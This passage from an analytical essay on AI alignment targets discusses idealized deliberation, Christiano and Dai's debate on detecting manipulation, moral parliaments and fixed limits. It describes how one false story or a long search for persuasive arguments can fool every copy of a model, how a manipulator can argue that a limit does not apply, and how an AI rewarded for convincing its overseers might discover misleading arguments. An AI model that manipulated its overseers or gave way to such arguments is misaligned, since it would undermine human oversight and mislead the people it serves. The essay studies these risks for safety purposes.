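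The second difference is that copies of a model share their weaknesses. Suppose one company employs 1,000 people to answer requests, and any false story would fool 50 of them, with different stories fooling different people. Another company uses 1,000 copies of one model, and one false story in 20 reliably fools every copy. Both have an average failure rate of 5%, but an attacker who finds a story that fools the model can use it on all 1,000 copies, whereas an attacker targeting the employees would have to find a different 50 people for each story.

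Shared weaknesses are also easier to repair. A developer who discovers the story can correct every copy of the model at once, whereas the first company has to train 1,000 people, and some won't read the material and many will forget it.

Most tests also put models at a disadvantage by demanding an immediate verdict, while a human adviser could first ask what the girlfriend had previously said about her anxiety. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their models the unaltered posts with no instructions, the models withheld a verdict on 21% of them and blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they had instructions. Some of the apparent instability in models' moral views may come from forcing them to choose when a question has no clear answer.

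### What a human benchmark can measure

A human benchmark is most useful for comparing the average performance of people and models on a particular kind of influence. For a fair comparison, researchers would give both groups the same cases in the same format, repeat some unchanged to measure noise, and vary both irrelevant features and relevant reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts would work well for this if different people read each version. Researchers would then report the gap between slip and uptake rates for each group, rather than a single score for how hard it is to manipulate.

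The result of any comparison would depend as much on the choice of people as on the choice of model. A nurse alone on a night shift is a different benchmark from a nurse who can ask a colleague, and employees who have received a warning are a different benchmark from those who haven't. An isolated, hurried person would set a low standard for the model, while a comparison with a well-run committee would test the committee's procedures as much as anyone's moral reasoning.

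Such a benchmark can expose faults that developers should be able to fix, such as answering "no" to both versions of the roommate question, which people don't do. But the benchmark can't show that a model is safe from a determined attacker, because nobody can search for a person's worst failure as thoroughly as for a model's. For example, an email assistant could fall for 14% of phishing emails, matching the hospital employees' average, because one email in seven fooled it every time. Any such email would work on everyone who used the assistant.

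## Whether AI should be aligned to what people would conclude by deliberating

An email assistant that never fell for phishing could still act on bad values. Several researchers would base the choice of its values on human deliberation, though under better conditions than most experiments provide.

Developers could align a system to people's moral views in three main ways: they could use what people judge now, what people would judge after idealized deliberation, or the outcome of a fair procedure such as a vote. These can give different answers. In the class experiment on meat, for example, most students didn't think eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, but studying the argument changed some of their minds. A system aligned to present opinion would help people buy the meat without comment. If more reading and discussion kept moving people the same way, they would conclude after idealized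 deliberation that eating it is wrong. A vote might produce a compromise, such as a tax, that few people would have chosen on reflection.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also discuss aligning AI directly to whatever is morally right. They think that if there is a correct target, it must be of this kind, but nobody agrees on what it is or how to measure it. Researchers know how to measure preferences, but some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record is poor enough that aligning powerful systems to its preferences could cause a catastrophe. Idealized deliberation is attractive because it starts from preferences, which researchers can observe, and might correct some of their faults.

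### Present opinion about people, robots and engineers

Even people's present opinions depend on what researchers ask about. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults a story about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. Diverting the train would save the four but kill another miner on a side rail. Each participant judged one of four agents.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should divert it, or program the robot to |
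|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, with a mention that engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie conclude that developers have to choose between the standards people apply to a human, to an AI system and to its designers. The clearest difference is the 13.4-point gap between the robot and the engineers in the last column. Several other gaps could be due to chance, including the 7.8-point gap between the engineers and the repairman on the same question.

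People may have a good reason to hold engineers to a stricter standard. A repairman makes one choice under pressure, while engineers have time to think and set a rule for every future accident. It is harder to justify the lower figures for the robot whose programmers the story mentions. Every robot has programmers, so participants learned little from the extra sentence that they couldn't have worked out, and part of the shift may be an ordinary framing effect. A survey can't settle which answer an AI system should follow. Asking which answer people would stand by after thinking about both is already a step towards idealized deliberation.

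### Reflective equilibrium and extrapolated volition

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of how such thinking should go. A person starts with moral judgements they feel sure of and principles that seem to explain those judgements. When the two conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing on reflection, and they continue until their judgements and principles fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. People who read about the transplant surgeon and then agreed less with a principle about saving lives had taken one such step. In the wider version, the person also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

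In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should work out the result of such reflection for all of humanity. The paper begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

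Supplying one missing fact is not enough to answer most moral questions. The AI would therefore predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but rationalizes the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Since Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified once his hatred faded, the AI would not count the murder as part of his volition. The procedure is meant to remove the kind of self-deception that appears in choice blindness experiments.

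"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. A majority doesn't always prevail, because a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

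A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, warns developers not to try this with their first advanced system, partly because even "know more" is hard to define without making value judgements. It says that if people's extrapolated wishes differ only about pizza toppings, the AI should leave people alone. If they don't even agree on avoiding extinction, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly and should rethink it. This is sensible, but it means the designers must use their present judgement to decide which results count as errors. Arbital also acknowledges that after a dozen attempts, the definition that finally passed would probably be the one whose flaws nobody could see.

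Arbital argues that people who disagree about morality could still accept the method, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment to measure it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, while it is disputed whether there is anything comparable for moral reflection to measure.

In 2012 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems on human feedback, sketched a process in which a simulated person reflects with almost unlimited time and computing power, and an AI system acts on the conclusions. His essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021) instead proposes that real people do the deliberating. Their AI systems would earn money, defend them and compete with rivals on their behalf, while the people took as long as they needed to decide what they wanted.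 The people would then tell the systems how to use whatever influence the systems had gained. The aim is to keep competitive pressure from determining what people end up valuing.

Christiano sees two difficulties with protecting deliberation from competition. Competition currently weeds out some foolish ideas, so a protected community could reach an absurd conclusion and spend vast resources acting on it. Persuasion is even harder to separate from deliberation, because people need to hear one another's arguments, and anyone who can offer an argument can also try to manipulate.

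### Idealizations that disagree

Idealized deliberation would remove many of the pressures that led people to obey harmful instructions in these cases. Milgram's participants had minutes to decide and nobody to consult but the experimenter. The restaurant staff believed they were talking to a police officer. With more time, accurate information and freedom to leave, most of them would probably have refused. Their failures are strong evidence against trusting what people decide under pressure, but only weak evidence against aligning AI to what people would conclude through idealized deliberation.

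The order effects among philosophers are more troubling, because having more time doesn't determine which case a person considers first, and years of training hadn't protected the philosophers. In 2021 Carlsmith raised a general version of this problem. He was sympathetic to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value, but he doubted that any one idealized version has a special claim to be the right one. A person might end up with different values if they read the same books and met the same people in a different order.

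He imagined a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can't explain why in terms ordinary Joe understands. Ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something wonderful or become alien to him.

A more everyday example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist could regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it, and would regard it as insightful afterwards. Whether idealized deliberation includes reading the novel therefore matters a great deal, and asking readers afterwards doesn't settle whether it should, because the novel has changed the values they would use to judge it.

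Carlsmith considered several ways to choose the right idealization. Giving people all the facts would correct their factual mistakes, but facts alone don't determine how much weight to give a principle when it conflicts with an intuition. People could choose how they want to reflect, but they might be undecided or choose badly. Letting their idealized selves choose is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Many processes would also pass the test of being approved by the people who went through them, including brainwashing effective enough to make its victims grateful for it.

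Christiano replied that idealization could proceed in small steps. A person might first get out of danger and have time to rest, then consult others, and each version of the person would judge what the next step should be. That seems better than jumping to galaxy Joe, because at each stage someone can still understand the change and object to it. But Christiano accepted that even the early steps involve value judgements, and that after the obvious improvements people would face hard choices between kinds of reflection.

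The disagreement would matter less if most reasonable processes reached similar conclusions. Carlsmith thought they might agree on some things, for example that few versions of him would want to maximize helium in the universe. An AI system could then act on what nearly all the versions agreed on and leave the rest open, as Yudkowsky proposed for differences between people. Nobody can run the processes, so we don't know how much the versions would agree on.

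### Values that evolution shaped

All of these idealizations start from human values, and those values may be faulty too. Dale and Saad ask you to imagine believing that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learning that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. If people value something because valuing it helped their ancestors reproduce, its appeal is little evidence that it is good.

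Some of these arguments target only particular values, such as the wish to punish wrongdoers or the habit of favouring our own species. If they succeed, people can use their other values to correct those. Broader versions target all our values. If those succeed, reflection would not help, because people would be using some unreliable values to check the rest.

The philosopher Sharon Street has used this problem to argue that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. If no moral standard exists apart from human reflection, evolution can't have led people away from one. This is the most direct defence of idealized deliberation as a target, because the result of that deliberation would itself be the right answer.

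Dale and Saad reply that evolutionary facts could still undermine particular values. Someone might believe that wasting food is always wrong but give up that belief after learning how evolution produced it. On Street's view, the belief would then be mistaken. Dale and Saad are right, but their example seems to favour idealized deliberation over present opinion, since reflection corrects the error. The defence also doesn't answer Carlsmith, because people who make reflection the standard still have to say which kind they mean.

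An AI system might encounter a philosophical argument after training and change its values in response. Dale and Saad think it should err towards changing them too little, because a bad response to an argument could make a safe system dangerous, and a good response wouldn't fix a system that was already dangerous.

### Arguments as adversarial examples

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks the human values that deliberation starts from may be reliable only in a small range of familiar situations. He compares them to image classifiers, which can work well on ordinary photographs but fail badly on ones that an adversary has slightly altered. Advanced AI could take people far outside the familiar range, either by creating situations unlike any in history or by searching for arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

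One researcher objected that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when something strange is happening. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and thought this often protects people from other people. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and Dai cited cults and Nazism as cases where the protection had already failed. Another commenter asked how someone's values could be wrong if those values are themselves the standard. Dai answered that reactions to unfamiliar situations may be close to random, and that it would be odd to treat random reactions as what a person really cares about. This answer assumes only that people would disown some of their own reactions, not that there is a moral truth independent of people.

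A long search for persuasive arguments, like persistence, can mislead even a judge who seems very robust. If each argument for a false conclusion has an independent 1% chance of persuading the judge, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because someone who has rejected 50 arguments for a conclusion will probably reject the next one too. Suppose instead that 40% of judges never move, and that each argument has a 1.67% chance of moving each of the others. The first argument still has an average chance of 1%, but a long search can now move at most 60% of judges instead of nearly all of them.

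| Arguments tried | Success if all judges are alike | Success if 40% never move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 49% |
| 300 | 95% | 60% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 60% |

The two groups would look almost the same in an experiment that tried 20 arguments. Worst-case robustness therefore depends heavily on the share of people who never change their minds, and short experiments provide almost no information about that share. The table also doesn't show whether those people are discerning or merely stubborn.

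How people combine their verdicts also matters. In a large assembly drawn from the second group, a long enough search would move about 60% of members, which is enough to win a simple majority vote but not a two-thirds vote.

Even without an attacker, an AI system that earned approval for convincing its overseers might find, by trial and error, the same misleading arguments an attacker would use. Idealized deliberation could have this problem too, because a person who considers every argument will encounter the misleading ones, though they would also hear the replies. If each round gave a judge who didn't hold a false conclusion a 1% chance of adopting it, and a judge who did hold it a 4% chance of abandoning it, the share of judges who were wrong would settle at 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, however long the process lasted. Good critics can therefore limit the effect of many bad arguments, which is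 a reason to include people who disagree.

### Dai and Christiano on telling deliberation from manipulation

Excluding manipulative arguments from the start would be better, if anyone could identify them. Dai and Christiano debated whether AI systems could identify them. Christiano had imagined automated systems that would read his messages first and warn him about their intended effects. Dai asked how the systems would handle an attacker who told an AI to talk to Christiano, perhaps for years, until he adopted some religion or moral theory and began spreading it to his friends. The conversation would look like an ordinary exchange about right and wrong.

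Dai suggested that Christiano's AI could protect Christiano by predicting what Dai would normally say and treating anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had manipulated Dai. But Dai objected that people who think for themselves sometimes change their minds in surprising ways. Dai's own AI might then warn that Christiano's AI would treat an honest new idea as a sign of manipulation. Moral progress would come to depend on what these filters predicted, and people might no longer trust one another enough to fix the filters.

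Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects. An attacker who generates many messages and sends the most manipulative one has to predict how the target will react. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction and then explain the error or block the message.

He stated the idea more formally using three quantities. X is the judgement a person would reach through idealized deliberation, X′ is the judgement they actually reach, and X″ is their AI system's best guess about X after seeing X′. If the AI has all the information the attacker has, the attacker can't predictably push X″ in either direction, because the AI already accounts for the message's effect. For example, if a message raises people's support for a policy by 20 points whatever its merits, and a person now reports support of 70, the AI can treat the answer as 50.

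This protects the AI's guess from being steered, but not necessarily the person. If a message were so powerful that everyone who read it reported 100, the AI would know not to trust their answers, but it could no longer learn about X by asking them. An attacker who only wanted to stop people from deliberating would have succeeded.

Dai answered that the attack might rest on a philosophical mistake that neither Christiano nor his AI could recognize. Such a mistake is harder to catch than a false statistic about immigration, because there is no accepted method for checking which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth.

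Christiano then considered an attacker who thinks of several natural remarks at each point in a conversation and always makes the one that pushes furthest towards the desired conclusion. Each remark would seem innocent, but together they could reveal the attack. If ordinary remarks each moved a listener's opinion up or down at random, with a standard deviation of one point, the combined effect of ten remarks would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. An attacker who picked the best of five remarks each time would move the listener by about 11.6 points on average, far more than chance would normally produce.

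However, an honest person with a strong case would also move the listener steadily in one direction. The defender sees only the remarks the attacker made, not the ones they rejected, so it may be unable to tell manipulation from good reasons. Christiano acknowledged this difficulty but thought it could arise only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and the listener and their AI don't, or when the listener has good reason to defer to a process that involves other people. But many moral conversations meet one of these conditions, and that is one reason people have them.

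Christiano's argument seems to work against an attacker who is no more capable than the defender, if the defender already has some idea of where honest deliberation would lead. The argument doesn't provide that idea, and he accepted that nobody has a full definition of idealized deliberation. So AI systems could probably protect people from many kinds of manipulation, but they can't yet settle which changes of mind count as manipulation in the hardest cases.

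He also suggested that people could postpone difficult moral questions until a dangerous period of competition was over. Dai was less hopeful about protecting people in the meantime. Someone certain of a simple ideology can tell their AI to block every challenge to it, but people who are unsure and want to learn have to keep listening, so those most willing to deliberate would be the easiest to manipulate.

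The two also disagreed about how much was at stake. In the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Dai thought bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. He still considered the problem comparable in importance to AI alignment and thought it received far less investment.

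Philosophers have begun to discuss a more modest version of the same problem, in which a personal AI adviser helps someone reflect on their values. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) defends such advisers against Matthieu Queloz. Queloz worries that in a dispute about what the user really values, the adviser could always point out that the user felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang replies that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that it would be just as reasonable to listen if 30 friends and relatives said the same thing.

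That reply is fair if the adviser presents the whole record. But 132 true examples could still mislead someone about themselves if they were chosen selectively, and few users could check the selection from memory. Lang would protect users by building the adviser to learn only from them, but admits it would be hard to verify that a company had done this. Thirty friends also have different interests and blind spots, while one adviser's errors may all be biased in the same direction.

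### Fair procedures and the people who run them

Even if people can't agree on the right kind of reflection, they might agree on how to settle their disagreements. In an early survey of 1,000 Americans, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that people tended to accept procedures such as democracy or debate for resolving moral conflicts. The survey asked them to imagine a future society whose members were much smarter than anyone today, better educated than professors, and determined to consider every perspective and find the best solution. To test how firm this support was, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe ran a follow-up in which AI systems with the same qualities would make the decisions, and agreement was much lower.

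Support also fell when respondents read that the procedure would reach the opposite of their view on abortion, or that the people deciding had different moral or political views. Changing only the wording of the answer options made little difference. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people will give power to such a procedure as long as trustworthy humans remain in control.

People might like a procedure only when it agrees with them, which would make it a poor way to settle disputes. But someone who is confident in their view on abortion can reasonably treat an answer they think is wrong as evidence against the procedure that produced it. Reflective equilibrium similarly allows people to give up a principle because of what it implies. Respondents may also have doubted that the AI systems would be benevolent, despite what the question said.

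Even a procedure that treats everyone equally can be easy to exploit. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one version of a "moral parliament", in which representatives of different views bargain over what to do. If the bargaining fails, a randomly chosen member decides everything. Suppose that 99% of members would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. The expected value of failure is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. The other members would do slightly better by giving the cruel 1% everything they wanted, as long as they themselves were left with at least zero. The rules alone give the cruel minority this power, without its having to persuade anyone.

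Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems that can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a defender of moral duties and a believer in common-sense morality. Researchers show them invented evidence that people believe early death is bad only because of evolution, then ask them to vote on killing someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the vote must be unanimous, one vote against is enough to prevent the killing.

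The benefit depends on how different the members are. If a long search has a 60% chance of moving each member and their weaknesses are unrelated, it has about a 22% chance (0.6³) of moving all three. Three copies of one model may share most of their weaknesses even if they play different parts, so the chance could be close to 60%. Dale and Saad also accept that the design suits only situations in which doing nothing is fairly safe. It would not suit a self-driving car on a motorway, which can't wait for the members to agree.

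### Limits that no argument may override

Developers can rely less on deliberation by ruling out certain actions in advance. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes fixed limits that the model is supposed to respect however persuasive the argument for crossing them. If the limits work as intended, the model would resemble the 40% of judges who never change their minds, at least on those questions. It would also resemble the students who couldn't answer Haidt's interviewer but still refused to approve of Julie and Mark, although its developers would have chosen this firmness deliberately.

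In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith gives a broader reason for building systems this way. If an AI system pursued long-term goals with enormous power, even a small flaw in those goals could be disastrous. He thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions safely and refuse to deceive people or seize power. These refusals should be based on the nature of the actions rather than a calculation about the distant future. Such systems wouldn't need perfect values, as long as they refused dangerous options in the situations they actually encountered.

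Relying on an AI to refuse certain actions tolerates more error, but Carlsmith acknowledges weaknesses. A system that also cares about long-term results may look for the nearest harmful option that its rules don't mention. Its motives may also be so unlike human ones that nobody can predict how it will apply a rule in a new situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in systems smarter than people, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that it could work. A manipulator could similarly get round a fixed limit by arguing that it doesn't apply to the case at hand, and the system would have to deliberate about whether it does.

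The main drawback of a fixed limit is that it also blocks good arguments. How much this matters depends on how often good arguments for an exception come up. Suppose a system meets 10,000 arguments for crossing a limit and only 10 of them are sound. The discerning judge from the first example, with a slip rate of 5% and an uptake rate of 70%, would accept 7 of the sound arguments and about 500 of the bad ones. A fixed limit would reject all 10,000, resulting in 10 mistakes, compared with about 503 for the judge. The judge would be the better choice only if missing a justified exception were more than about 70 times as bad as making an unjustified one.

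If half of the 10,000 arguments were sound, the judge would make 1,750 mistakes, while the fixed limit would result in 5,000. Fixed limits therefore make most sense where justified exceptions are very rare and a mistake could be irreversible, as with helping someone make a biological weapon. They are much less suitable for questions such as how to treat animals, where people have good reason to expect their views to improve.

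A limit can also preserve the errors of the people who wrote it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. A limit that only forbids certain actions would do less damage than a permanent goal like that, because it leaves people free to change their minds about everything else. But a system that refused to help with anything its developers wrongly considered immoral would still impose their mistake on all its users at once.

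Developers can lessen this drawback by letting people revise the limits slowly, outside any conversation with the system. Dale and Saad favour a similar arrangement, in which AI systems resist arguments for changing their values but allow human overseers to correct them. A user with a clever argument then couldn't talk the system out of a limit in one conversation, but a sound argument could still persuade its developers over several months. The limits would again depend on human deliberation, with more time and more critics than a user's conversation allows. Anyone who wants to remove a limit would therefore have a reason to try to manipulate the people who can change it.
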